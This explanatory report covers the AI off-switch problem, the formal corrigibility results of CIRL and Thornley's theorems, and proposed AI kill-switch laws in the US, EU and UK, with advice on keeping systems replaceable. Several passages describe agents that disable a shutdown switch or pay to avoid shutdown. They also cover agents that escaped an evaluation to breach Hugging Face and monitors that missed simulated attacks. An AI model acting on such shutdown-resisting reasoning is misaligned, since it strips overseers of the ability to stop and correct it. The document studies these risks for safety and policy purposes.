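A robot that is certain about what people want has even less reason to defer. If it is sure that the action is worth +10, acting gives 10 and deferring gives 10 − 10e, where e is the chance of human error, so acting is better whenever e is above zero. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) extends the analysis to a robot that estimates people's preferences from what they communicate. In that model, a robot that is certain about those preferences will disable the switch if people are not fully rational.

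Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also derive a general formula for a robot whose beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of deferring is

Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × Pr(C)

where π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action of value U, π′ is how quickly that probability rises as the action gets better, and C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows when the robot is less certain and she is better at telling good actions from bad ones. The second is what the robot would expect to lose if she overruled it just as often but at random.

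Making the robot as uncertain as possible would not solve the problem, because the robot would then be of little use. If a maintenance agent asked about every switch, the engineer would also be back to approving two hundred plans in a shift. She would make more mistakes, which would give the agent less reason to ask her.

### Errors in the machine's beliefs

The robot in the game knows how to learn from the human's choice. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) asks what happens if a programmer has made an error in building this ability. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the general theory behind the game.) In Carey's example, there is a 10 per cent chance that the robot's formula for human values has a plus sign where there should be a minus. The faulty robot may work out from the human's orders exactly which situation it is in, but it will still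 count a heavy loss to her as a large gain, so an order to stop gives it no reason to stop.

Carey calculates that the faulty robot does the worst damage in 5 per cent of all cases. The human loses 50 in each of these cases, which lowers her average result by 2.5. She can never gain more than 2, so on average she would do better without the robot. If the robot is built to obey the shutdown instruction without judging whether that is a good idea, she can expect to gain 0.9. But this protection fails if the robot can take a route on which the button doesn't work.

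Carey argues that the theorems about uncertain machines are "no substitute for a working shutdown button". This is also a reason for the network company to put its stop mechanism in the substation gateways, which can block the agent even if the agent does not comply.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) raises two doubts that apply even if the programmers make no mistakes. One is that the machine may not value information. The game relies on reasoning like that of the statistician I. J. Good, who proved in 1967 that free information never makes a decision worse in expectation. His proof covers agents that maximise expected utility and are certain that they will update their beliefs correctly. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes may prefer not to ask, because the answer could mislead it. Exact updating may also take more computation than a real machine can manage,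 and a machine that understood this could not be certain that it would update correctly.

Neth's other doubt is that the machine may misunderstand the answer. He adapts an example of Russell's, in which an assistant called Rob is considering booking an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks its value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average, and asking her first is worth only slightly more, 40.5. Rob should therefore book without asking if he would misread her yes or no more than about 1.2 per cent of the time. A machine that is nearly sure its choice is right may stop deferring because of a small communication problem.

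Neth assumes for the sake of argument that AI agents follow such decision rules, but notes that nothing in the design of today's language models obviously corresponds to them. This limits how far both the reassuring theorems and the objections to them apply to these models.

### Private information and the cost of asking

The human in the original game knows everything that matters to the decision. In practice, the maintenance agent may have readings from a thousand sensors that the engineer hasn't seen, while she may know about a hospital's plans that nobody has entered in the system. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) studies this situation.

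In one of their examples, an assistant has code that will delete some files for a human. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the code is the legacy or the modern kind. Neither knows what the other knows, and all four combinations are equally likely. Running the code has these values for both of them:

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
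|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the human does best to refuse on version 1.0, where running the code is worth −1 on average, and to agree on version 2.0, where it is worth +2. This policy is worth 1 overall. If the assistant instead runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, they also gain the 3 from running legacy code on version 1.0, and the average rises to 1.75. The best policy for both of them therefore includes running some code without asking her, even though she is perfectly rational and they want the same thing.

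The owner benefits from this policy, so the machine is not turning against her. But a machine that always defers will sometimes get worse results, and its designer may be tempted not to accept them.

Full communication between the human and the assistant would solve this problem. If either can tell the other everything it has observed, the one who receives the information can safely make the decision alone. However, Garber and colleagues find that limited communication can make the assistant defer less to the human, and so can giving the human more information. An assistant that already knows everything the human knows never needs to defer. The most capable systems, which people would most want to be able to stop, might be in that position.

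The original game also assumes that the robot loses nothing by asking the human. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* shows that small changes to this assumption, to the human's rationality or to the number of times the two play can lead the robot to stop accepting correction. In the example with +10 and −10, the robot gains 4 more by deferring than by acting, so it should stop asking if getting an answer loses it more than 4. Other agents can cause such a loss, as when a rival's agent books the last repair crew while the maintenance agent waits for approval. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, examines whether agents that would each accept oversight on their own still do so when they interact.

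### Thornley's theorems

Thornley's argument covers a wider class of agents than the ones Soares and colleagues studied, because it does not assume that they maximise expected utility. It begins with a situation in which the agent can leave the shutdown button alone, try to prevent people from pressing it, or try to get it pressed. These choices affect only the probability of a shutdown. For example, the probability might be 30 per cent if the agent leaves the button alone, 10 per cent if it interferes to prevent a shutdown, and 90 per cent if it tries to cause one. Thornley proves three theorems, which in rough form are:

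1. An agent that prefers to stay on will try to prevent people from pressing the button, and an agent that prefers to shut down will try to cause it.
2. An agent that discriminates finely enough between outcomes to be useful will often have one of these preferences.
3. An agent that is patient enough to be useful will pay a price now to influence the button later, and the more patient it is, the more it will pay.

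The third theorem is a problem for the network company, which needs an agent that plans years ahead. Such an agent could give up some repairs this week to avoid being shut down next month.

The theorems hold only if the agent meets certain conditions, most of which look harmless. For example, its preference between two options must not depend on what else is available, and it must care about the results of interfering with the shutdown button but not about the interference itself. An agent that reliably leaves the button alone must violate at least one condition, so Thornley treats the conditions as a list of places to look for a solution. At first glance, no violation is clearly both feasible in a useful agent and helpful for keeping that agent shutdownable.

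Thorstad thinks the condition about interference is the weak point, and compares the agent to his dog. The dog would rather eat the disgusting thing it has found on a walk, but once Thorstad tells it to drop the thing, it would rather drop it. Similarly, an agent might prefer to keep running and still prefer to stop when asked. The request is evidence that something has gone wrong, and an agent that respects people's wishes will not be indifferent to ignoring them.

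Thornley argues that it would be hard to train an agent to dislike interfering with its shutdown button. Thorstad replies that this special training is necessary only if the agent is already inclined to ignore urgent requests to stop. The disagreement therefore depends on how much ordinary training teaches an agent to respect people's wishes, which the theorems cannot establish.

### An agent that does not care how long it runs

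To address this, Thornley proposes training agents to have preferences only between possible courses of events, or "trajectories", of the same length. The maintenance agent would prefer a one-month trajectory with more repairs to a one-month trajectory with fewer. But it would have no preference between a one-month trajectory and a two-month one, however many repairs each contained.

This lack of preference differs from ordinary indifference. If the agent were indifferent between five repairs in a short run and nine in a long one, it would prefer the long run if that offered a tenth repair, which would give it a reason to avoid shutdown. Under Thornley's proposal, the agent doesn't rank the two runs against each other, and a tenth repair doesn't change that. Similarly, a person might not rank a career in music against one in law, and still not rank them if the law firm offered slightly more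 money.

Thorstad describes tests in which Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents in gridworlds, simple games where the player moves between squares and collects coins. Some squares held a button that made the game last longer. The researchers rewarded the agents for collecting as many coins as possible in the time they had, and for choosing long and short games equally often. The agents learned to do both almost perfectly.

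Thorstad objects that Thornley's kind of agent performs worse, a loss he calls a "safety tax". In a game that lasts two moves, or five if the agent presses a button, a standard agent learns to press it and uses the extra moves to collect more coins. Thornley's kind of agent presses it only half the time, however many coins the longer game offers, so the loss has no upper limit.

How much this matters depends on who should decide how long the agent runs. A power network company would probably want to make that decision itself, so an agent that works well for however long it is allowed to run may be what it needs. The loss is more serious if part of the agent's job is to keep itself running, for example by surviving a power failure. Collecting coins on a grid is also much simpler than managing a power network, so the results may not carry over.

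*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) combines several of these ideas. The three requirements in its title are uncertainty about human preferences, options that the agent does not rank, and some values that no amount of another value can outweigh. For shutdown, the third could mean that no number of extra repairs would justify blocking an instruction to stop. Soares and colleagues had warned that an agent with such an absolute priority, required to preserve its shutdown behaviour "at all costs", might spend enormous resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

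### An obedient machine that nobody stops

Even if a machine always defers to a human, its safety depends on the human's decision. In the off-switch game, the human loses nothing by stopping the robot. Once people depend on a system, stopping it has a cost, *c*, which the withdrawal-cost model can estimate. The following extension of the game is an invented illustration, not a published result.

The action is again worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and the human always judges it correctly. If it is harmful, she loses 10 by letting it go ahead or *c* by stopping it, so she stops it only if *c* is below 10. In that case, deferring to her is worth an average of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × *c*, or 6 − 0.4*c*.

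| Cost of stopping, *c* | What she does if the action is harmful | Value of deferring | Value of acting immediately |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Stops it | 6 | 2 |
| 5 | Stops it | 4 | 2 |
| 9 | Stops it | 2.4 | 2 |
| 10 or more | Lets it go ahead | 2 | 2 |

In the last row, the robot may be as corrigible as Soares and colleagues want. It describes its plan truthfully, waits for an answer and would stop immediately if she told it to. She knows that the plan is harmful but lets it continue because stopping it would be at least as bad for her. The robot would pass a test of whether it obeys shutdown commands.

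When stopping the system causes a large loss, human errors also do more damage, because wrongly stopping a good action now adds the loss *c*. If *c* is 5, deferring to the person is worth 4 − 11*e*, where *e* is her error rate. Deferring is then better than acting directly only if she errs less than about 18 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent when stopping caused no loss. In this model, greater dependence therefore gives people less reason to use the switch and the machine less reason to let them keep it.

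The human in this example bears all of the harm. If households bore half of it, the network company would stop using the switch once *c* reached 5, not 10.

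## Who should have the power to order a shutdown?

The off-switch game has one human and one switch, but in an electricity network several parties could order a maintenance agent to stop, and each would lose something different by doing so. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, considers it "dangerously unclear" who would trigger a shutdown under the proposed laws, what would be shut off and when that would be justified.

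### What each party can see and stop

| Party | What it can see | What it can stop | How it might misuse or neglect the power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer | What the agent does to its own equipment | Its own agent | Keep a profitable agent running while outsiders bear the harm |
| Developer | Requests and answers from all its customers | The hosted model, for one customer or all | Ignore a danger to outsiders, or drop a model its customers still need |
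| Cloud host | Who uses how much computing power, but usually not what for | The computers behind one customer or one site | Cut off a developer whose models compete with its own |
| National government | What companies report, plus its own intelligence | Any company within its jurisdiction, by order | Punish a company it dislikes, or cut off foreign customers |
| International body | What member states let its inspectors see | Only what those states will enforce | Hold back one group of countries for the benefit of another |

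Deployers have the narrowest switches. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes MuleSoft's "Agent Kill Switch", which can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account, and blocks the credentials the agent needs. The AI INSIGHT Act, one of four bills in ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*, would similarly let US federal agencies see which agents are on their networks and shut them off.

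Developers see far more, but they still miss a lot. Since the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI has used an AI monitor that reads its agents' written reasoning and alerts staff. If the staff can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they must pause the activity. OpenAI says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but it is easier to design an alarm for an attack you have already studied. Anthropic tested its own monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, ten times each. According to Axios, half of the attacks escaped detection every time, and the monitoring reliably caught only eight.

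No international body can order a worldwide shutdown. The European Commission comes closest, since it can have a general-purpose model withdrawn from the EU market. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed AI chips that run only with a valid licence. Under a related proposal, quoted on Slashdot, a regulator could renew each chip's licence periodically, and chips with expired licences would slow down or stop. An international regulator could then halt a system by refusing to renew its chips' licences. But a unanimity rule would let any one member country switch off everyone else's chips if the vote were on renewals, or keep a dangerous system running if the vote were on a shutdown. Barnett and colleagues found in 2025 that no working prototype of chips with built-in limits existed.

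Today, only national governments and, within the EU, the Commission can overrule a company. They tend to know the least about a particular system, because most of what they know comes from the company they would be overruling.

### The AI Kill Switch Act, step by step

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917) in the US House on July 23, 2026.

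1. **Coverage.** The bill covers an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. It covers a company that operates such a system, or a product containing one, offers the technology to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Purely personal, academic and non-commercial uses are exempt.
2. **Capability.** Within 90 days of enactment, the Department of Homeland Security must issue a rule through CISA, its cybersecurity agency. The rule must require companies to keep the ability to stop a model from running, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down.
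3. **Graduated measures.** In writing the rule, the department must consider requiring milder measures as well, such as slowing the system, disabling one capability or moving dependent operations to a backup or an earlier version. It must also consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure.
4. **Reporting.** A company must report a "covered incident" within 15 days of learning about it. This means sabotage of a lawful shutdown instruction, unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes $100 million in damage, concealment from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, or a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.
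5. **The order.** If the secretary of homeland security determines that a covered incident has occurred, the secretary may order the company to take proportionate action, up to a full shutdown. The secretary must consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence.
6. **Compliance.** The company must preserve the weights and operating records, notify users as far as practicable, and confirm that it has carried out the order. The department then checks.
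7. **Appeal.** The company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force. If the secretary does not answer within five days, the request fails. The company can also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order.
8. **Fines.** The department can fine a company up to $2 million a day for violations, and up to $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions.

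The provision on backups is weaker than it may look, because the department only has to consider requiring companies to be able to move dependent operations. Even a firm duty would be of limited help to the network company, since a developer can offer an earlier model but cannot bring back the planners who left or the scheduling program whose licence lapsed. The bill also requires companies to act "as soon as practicable" but does not mention a safe state. If the developer stopped the model while the agent was moving a village from one line to another, it could leave the village without power and still comply fully.

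An order can be given only after an incident has happened, so a developer's warning that its model might soon do something terrible would not be enough. The grounds are otherwise very broad, because the incident need not have hurt anyone. A loss-of-control scenario includes a system "behaving contrary to the instruction" of its developer or operator in a context relating to critical infrastructure. Read literally, this would cover a maintenance agent that opened line 14 after an engineer told it not to. The requirement that action be proportionate is then the main protection against shutting down the whole model over one switch.

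The fines may also be too small for the largest developers. A company that earned $50 billion a year from a model would take in about $137 million a day, nearly seven times the maximum daily fine for ignoring an order, so the fine alone would not make obeying more profitable. The company would probably still obey, because the attorney general could sue and few companies want to defy their own government during an emergency.

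### Would it have applied to the Hugging Face breach?

Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in the breach, but the bill might not have covered that breach. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) gives two reasons. A covered incident must take place "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and the breach began in an internal evaluation. The bill also concerns systems that a company offers to others, but the breach involved a model that OpenAI had not released.

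The department could dispute the first obstacle. The bill defines red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws, as testing in a controlled environment, and Hugging Face's live systems were not part of one. On that reading, what the agents did after breaking out of the test was not red-teaming. OpenAI could reply that the evaluation was still running and that the bill also exempts "other structured testing", which it does not define. The second obstacle seems harder to overcome, because the $500 million in revenue must come from the technology in question and an unreleased model earns nothing. The department might argue that the unreleased model was only a new version of one already on sale.

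Even a law that clearly applied would have come too late, since OpenAI did not connect the attack to its agents until a week after it ended. A legal duty to report incidents might have helped more, because OpenAI's engineers saw unauthorised traffic in May and the duty would have given them a reason to find out what it was. But the 15 days start only when a company becomes aware of an incident, so a company that investigates slowly has longer to report.

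A rival bill, the FRONTIER Act, would cover internal use. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four others in July. The right-hand column below is based on the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives the order | Secretary of homeland security | Secretary of commerce |
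| Grounds | A covered incident has occurred | A present or impending risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage |
| Unreleased models in internal use | Probably outside the bill | Covered |
| Length of the order | No limit | 45 days if provisional, 90 days if final, renewable on a fresh finding |
| First appeal | The secretary reconsiders | A hearing where the secretary must justify the order |
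| Penalty for disobeying | Up to $20 million a day | Up to $10 million per violation per day; wilful violations are crimes |

The FRONTIER Act therefore applies in the right place but sets a higher threshold for danger. The commerce secretary would have had to find that agents breaking into a software company created an imminent risk of mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage. The secretary could have argued this, given what else such agents might have attacked, but it is far from obvious.

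### Its chances of becoming law

In late November 2026, the AI Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended on January 3, after which he would have to reintroduce it. House Speaker Mike Johnson had said in September that Congress could not rush AI legislation, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects the new Democratic majorities to press for safety laws for advanced models, but considers the laws' scope and timing uncertain under divided government.

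President Trump is a bigger obstacle to the bill than the calendar. In September he said that existing powers were adequate, and Reuters took this as a sign that he would not sign new rules for AI (*US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, 2026). Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes. Lau, Frame and colleagues put the incoming Democrats at 259 or more in the House and 56 in the Senate (*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). The bill has some Republican cosponsors, but an override would need dozens of Republican votes.

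A bill that would give the government less power has also failed to advance quickly. Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require a kill switch but let the developer decide whether to use it. On September 16 he asked the Senate to fast-track the bill, and Senator Rand Paul objected that an open-ended mandate could affect everything from search engines to software that checks prescriptions (News, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026). The thresholds in Lieu's bill partly address Paul's concern, since few makers of prescription software would meet them. However, software built on a covered model would still stop working if that model were shut down.

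### The law in Europe, California and Britain

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act gives the power to stop a high-risk system to the people who oversee it. The provider must build in a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings the system to a halt in a safe state, and the deployer's staff operate it. At the network company, that is the engineer in the control room. Article 14 addresses the weakness in the AI Kill Switch Act, because a stop that left a crew beside an unearthed line would not meet the requirement. But it doesn't help the engineer if her employer relies on the system too heavily to let her stop it. Like the AI Act's other main requirements for high-risk systems, Article 14 will not apply to electricity supply until December 2027.

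The European Commission has had a broader power since August 2, 2026. Under Article 93, it can ask the provider of a general-purpose model to reduce a serious risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall it. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the company with $50 billion in revenue, 3 per cent would be $1.5 billion, equal to 75 days of the maximum fine in the American bill.

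This power suits a dangerous product better than one that is out of control. The Commission can first open a structured dialogue with the provider, and it must hear the provider before imposing a fine. These steps are sensible for a model with a persistent fault but slow for an attack that lasts three days. Withdrawing a model from the European market also leaves it running everywhere else.

California's legislature passed a shutdown bill, Senate Bill 1047, in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. Before training a model that would cost over $100 million and take more than 10²⁶ operations, a developer would have needed the ability to carry out a "full shutdown". The requirement covered training and all copies under the developer's control, so it would have applied to an unreleased model like the one at Hugging Face. Large cloud hosts would have needed a similar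 ability to cut off a customer's computing power. Like Lieu's bill, SB 1047 called for considering the damage a shutdown could do to critical infrastructure, but it left the decision to stop mainly with the developer. Newsom objected that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

In spring 2026, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed adding a clause to Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Under the clause, regulations could let a minister direct the shutdown of data centres, or of AI systems they use or deploy, in an "AI security or operational emergency", according to the text in ControlAI's *Alex Sobel's amendment*. ControlAI, a campaign group that helped to propose the clause, reports in *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* that more than ten MPs from several parties supported it. Sobel told the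 Commons on June 2 that most people would be surprised to learn that no such power existed, according to Parallel Parliament's *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate* (2026).

Sobel may have overstated the gap. Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Third sitting) Debate* (2026) records that the government's bill already lets the minister issue directions on national-security grounds, and a direction to a data centre might achieve much the same. The new clause would only have allowed ministers to create the switch by regulation.

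The Commons debated the bill's new clauses on June 16, and by August the bill was before a committee of the House of Lords. In September Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed a similar power there, so the Commons had probably not adopted Sobel's clause. Either version could cut off unrelated customers in a data centre but miss copies of the model in other countries.

### Why not leave it to the company?

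MyJoyOnline's *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI goes rogue* notes that American developers are not required to keep a means of shutting their systems down. It quotes Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who compared the industry to a car with a gas pedal but no brake. However, Anthropic suspended its own Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within hours, which suggests that developers often do have a means of shutting their systems down. The better argument for giving government the power to order a shutdown is that developers might not choose to use it.

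Suppose a hosted model has a fault with a 20 per cent chance of causing $1 billion of harm. Shutting the model down would cost the developer $50 million in lost sales and its customers another $100 million. The total of $150 million is less than the expected harm of $200 million. But a developer that expects to pay for only a tenth of the harm faces an expected loss of $20 million if it keeps the model running and $50 million if it shuts it down, so it keeps the model running.

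Making the developer liable for all the harm would work in this example, but it can also lead the developer to shut down a system that should keep running. If the chance of harm were 10 per cent, the expected harm would be $100 million, and stopping would do more damage than it prevented. A fully liable developer would still stop, because it would compare the $100 million with the $50 million it would lose itself and ignore what its customers would lose. OpenAI's sudden removal of GPT-4o in 2025 showed how easily a developer can overlook its customers' losses.

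A government could in principle take everyone's losses into account, but it is less certain that it would. The public would probably blame an official more for letting a disaster happen than for interrupting a few thousand businesses, so officials may order too many shutdowns. They may order too few if the developer is a large employer or a military supplier. Companies sometimes stop without an order, at their own expense, as OpenAI did when it paused training and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, though nobody outside the company depended on that model yet.

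### The objections to a government switch

CyberScoop's op-ed *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes* argues that a mandatory switch is a deliberately built weakness that attackers will find. It compares the bill to the Clipper Chip, an encryption device with built-in government access that the US National Security Agency developed in 1993. Researchers found a serious flaw in it a year later. The comparison is weaker than the op-ed suggests. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the company would carry out each order and the department would get no direct access to its servers, so the government would have no switch of its own. Developers of hosted models can already stop them, so attackers already have that target. The bill might give attackers a new way to attack, by forging orders, but a company could guard against this by confirming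 each order through a second channel.

In 1994, Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, showed that users of the Clipper Chip could keep its encryption while defeating the government's access. An AI agent or its owner might similarly evade a shutdown. The danger from attackers is more serious for licensed chips, because the switch would be new and one stolen signing key might stop computers in many countries.

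Political misuse is a bigger concern. The government twice designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in a dispute over contract terms, and a federal judge called one of the designations unlawful retaliation. The June order that led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 for everyone gave no details of the security concern. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's argument that the government has enormous power over advanced AI but no coherent legal standard for using it.

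Supporters of a shutdown law can cite the same episode. If the government can already shut a model down through export controls, a statute with clear grounds and a right of appeal might restrain the government. The FRONTIER Act would do this better than Lieu's bill, because federal officials could restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk only under that act, although an administration could still avoid this limit by giving a different reason. Lieu's bill would leave export controls available and add a second power, under which the same official would decide whether an incident had occurred and hear the first appeal.

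A shutdown can also hurt the people who depend on the system. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warns that a shutdown could disrupt work overnight and cause economic harm if officials trigger it too aggressively or without clear standards. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security expects smaller companies to be at greater risk because they are more likely to depend on the same few models. Graduated measures reduce this damage when officials know which capability is dangerous. Otherwise, the bills give customers very little protection. Under Lieu's bill, users get notice if practicable, and only the developer can ask the secretary to reconsider. The network company could lose its maintenance planner with no right to explain the effect on the grid.

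Finally, a switch could make people feel safer than they are. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, warns in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) of "a sort of false baseline of safety", where companies meet the legal minimum and stop competing to be safer. Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point told ITPro that AI now runs on phones, laptops and physical networks, and somebody would have to find all of these before shutting it down. Guccione agrees that a switch would not make AI secure, but thinks it would set an emergency minimum for developers. A minimum seems better than nothing, as long as the department tests it. The bill has the department check compliance after an emergency order, but does not require companies to practise a shutdown beforehand.

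These objections are mostly reasons to limit the power to order a shutdown, rather than to withhold it. Deployers and developers should be free to stop their own systems without waiting for permission, because they can act fastest. A government order makes sense when they refuse, or when the danger falls mainly on people who are not their customers. The order should expire unless the government justifies it again, and it should specify the mildest measure likely to work and the state the system must be in when it stops. Companies that run essential services should have a chance to be heard before the order is issued if there is time, or soon afterwards if not.

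### The foreign customer

A foreign customer has even less protection. Suppose the network company is British and the developer of its model is American. An American secretary could order the developer to stop the model, and a contract promising uninterrupted service would not protect the company. The company could not ask the secretary to reconsider, and it has no vote in American elections. The export order of June 2026 targeted foreign nationals in particular, including those in allied countries.

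The CyberScoop op-ed asks which foreign governments would want American agents under these conditions, and notes that Europe is already developing alternatives. American developers could answer that a hosted service from any country can end this way, and that a published procedure is less alarming than an improvised one. That is true, but a foreign company still has to consider whether the supplier might cut it off, or whether the supplier's government might force the supplier to do so.

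Discussing Clement-Jones's proposal, ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* argues that Britain also needs to rely less on foreign technology. A British minister with a switch could stop a dangerous system in a British data centre, but could not restart an American model that British hospitals depended on. If the network company ran an open-weight model on its own computers, neither an American developer nor its government could switch the model off remotely. Only the company or a British authority could then order a shutdown in an emergency, and the company might refuse to.

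## How can an AI system be kept replaceable once others depend on it?

An electricity company that runs an open-weight model on its own computers doesn't have to worry about a foreign government cutting it off. But it may still have to stop its maintenance agent because of a fault, and then it needs another way to plan repairs. The withdrawal cost depends on the loss per day, the number of days until a substitute works and the one-off costs of the change. The company can reduce all three, but it has to do most of this in advance, when the agent is working well and nobody wants to spend money preparing to do without it.

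### A fallback and people who can use it

The simplest preparation is to keep the old scheduling program. It plans less well than the agent, so the company might use it only for urgent repairs and postpone the rest. This lowers the daily loss but does not shorten the time needed to get a full substitute.

A fallback also has to last as long as the company may need it. NEPIC's *Kill switches in artificial intelligence*, a lawyers' guide for businesses, gives the example of an accountancy practice whose AI agent signs up new clients. The practice might tolerate losing the agent for a few days, but weeks or months without it could be disastrous. Similarly, the network company can safely postpone routine repairs for a week, but after three months some of them will be urgent.

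The licence fee is small, and the greater danger is that the fallback stops working without anyone noticing. The company may have renamed substations since it last used the program, or the program may now read its list of lines from a file that the agent maintains, in which case it would fail when the agent does.

The program also needs planners, so the company could employ a small crew to plan a different district by hand each week. A trained crew lowers the daily loss further and reduces the one-off cost of retraining, but the company has to pay their salaries and accept slightly worse plans in one district. The crew may still be too small to plan forty districts at once, or may have practised only in calm weather. The colonoscopy studies leave it unclear how fast skills fade, so the company would do better to compare the crew's plans with the agent's every few months than to assume that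 a weekly session is enough.

NEPIC also suggests using older AI models, because governments are more likely to shut down the newest and most powerful ones. This would have worked in June 2026, when Anthropic suspended Fable 5 but kept its older models running. But an older model is also closer to the date when its developer will retire it.

### A second supplier

A second supplier mainly shortens the wait for a full substitute. The integrator connects the agent to two developers' models, and the company tests both before it needs the second. By contrast, the Pentagon had to find and approve replacements for Claude after deciding to remove it, which is probably one reason the removal took seven months.

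To keep the second model ready, the company could have it plan the same repairs as the first without carrying them out. Engineers would compare the two sets of plans and investigate the differences. They would have to repeat this whenever either developer updated its model. The company would pay for two models and roughly twice the testing, and it might also have to give up features that only one model offers.

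Two suppliers can still fail together if they rent computers from the same cloud host or are subject to the same government. NEPIC points out that hosting a model in Britain does not prevent an American developer from shutting it down remotely. A developer that many network companies name as their second supplier may also be unable to serve them all at once.

### Expiry dates, limits and circuit breakers

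A company can make an agent's permission to run expire unless somebody renews it. Under the credential described earlier, the agent's authority ended every evening. The company could also set an expiry date for the whole service, so that a named manager has to decide each quarter whether to continue. It can make renewal depend on things that lower the withdrawal cost, such as a successful test of the fallback in the previous month, because an expiry date alone does not lower it. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) recommend relaxing approval requirements for agents that have proved reliable. The company could also require staff to show that they can manage without an agent before it gets wider permissions.

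Renewal can become a formality, because managers are unlikely to refuse it once stopping the agent would cost $70 million. The company therefore has to enforce the condition from the first year. Permission can also lapse by accident. In December 2018, an expired certificate in Ericsson software cut off mobile data for millions of customers of the British network O2 for most of a day. The maintenance agent's permission should therefore expire on a quiet weekday, after several warnings, and the fallback should then take over.

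Another option is to limit how much of the network one AI system may run. If the agent plans repairs in only half the districts, stopping it causes a smaller daily loss, and the people who plan the other half stay in practice. The company gives up the savings it could have made in those districts. The limit achieves little if the other half uses a different product built on the same model, and the company may not know that it does. EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026) reports that the European Central Bank (ECB) raised a similar concern about finance in November 2026, finding that AI can expose financial firms to shared risks even when they use it for different tasks.

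Circuit breakers limit how far problems spread between connected systems. A breaker in the warehouse's ordering program, for example, could check the agent's schedule each night. If the schedule was missing or called for ten times the usual number of transformers, the program would use the last normal schedule and alert a person. This would lower the daily loss because the warehouse could keep working after the agent stopped.

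But an old schedule may be badly wrong after a storm, and a breaker that is too sensitive will interrupt normal work. Breakers can also encourage the behaviour they are meant to stop. In January 2016 China's stock exchanges introduced a breaker that ended trading for the day if the main share index fell by 7 per cent. It halted trading twice in four days, and the regulator suspended it, partly because traders seemed to hurry to sell before the halt. Contractors' booking agents might similarly rush to reserve crews if they could tell a breaker was about to cut them off.

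### Rehearsing the shutdown

The company can rehearse a shutdown by stopping the agent for a while and measuring how much it loses each day and how long it takes to put a substitute in place. Until it does, its figures for both are guesses. The rehearsal may also reveal connections that nobody knew about.

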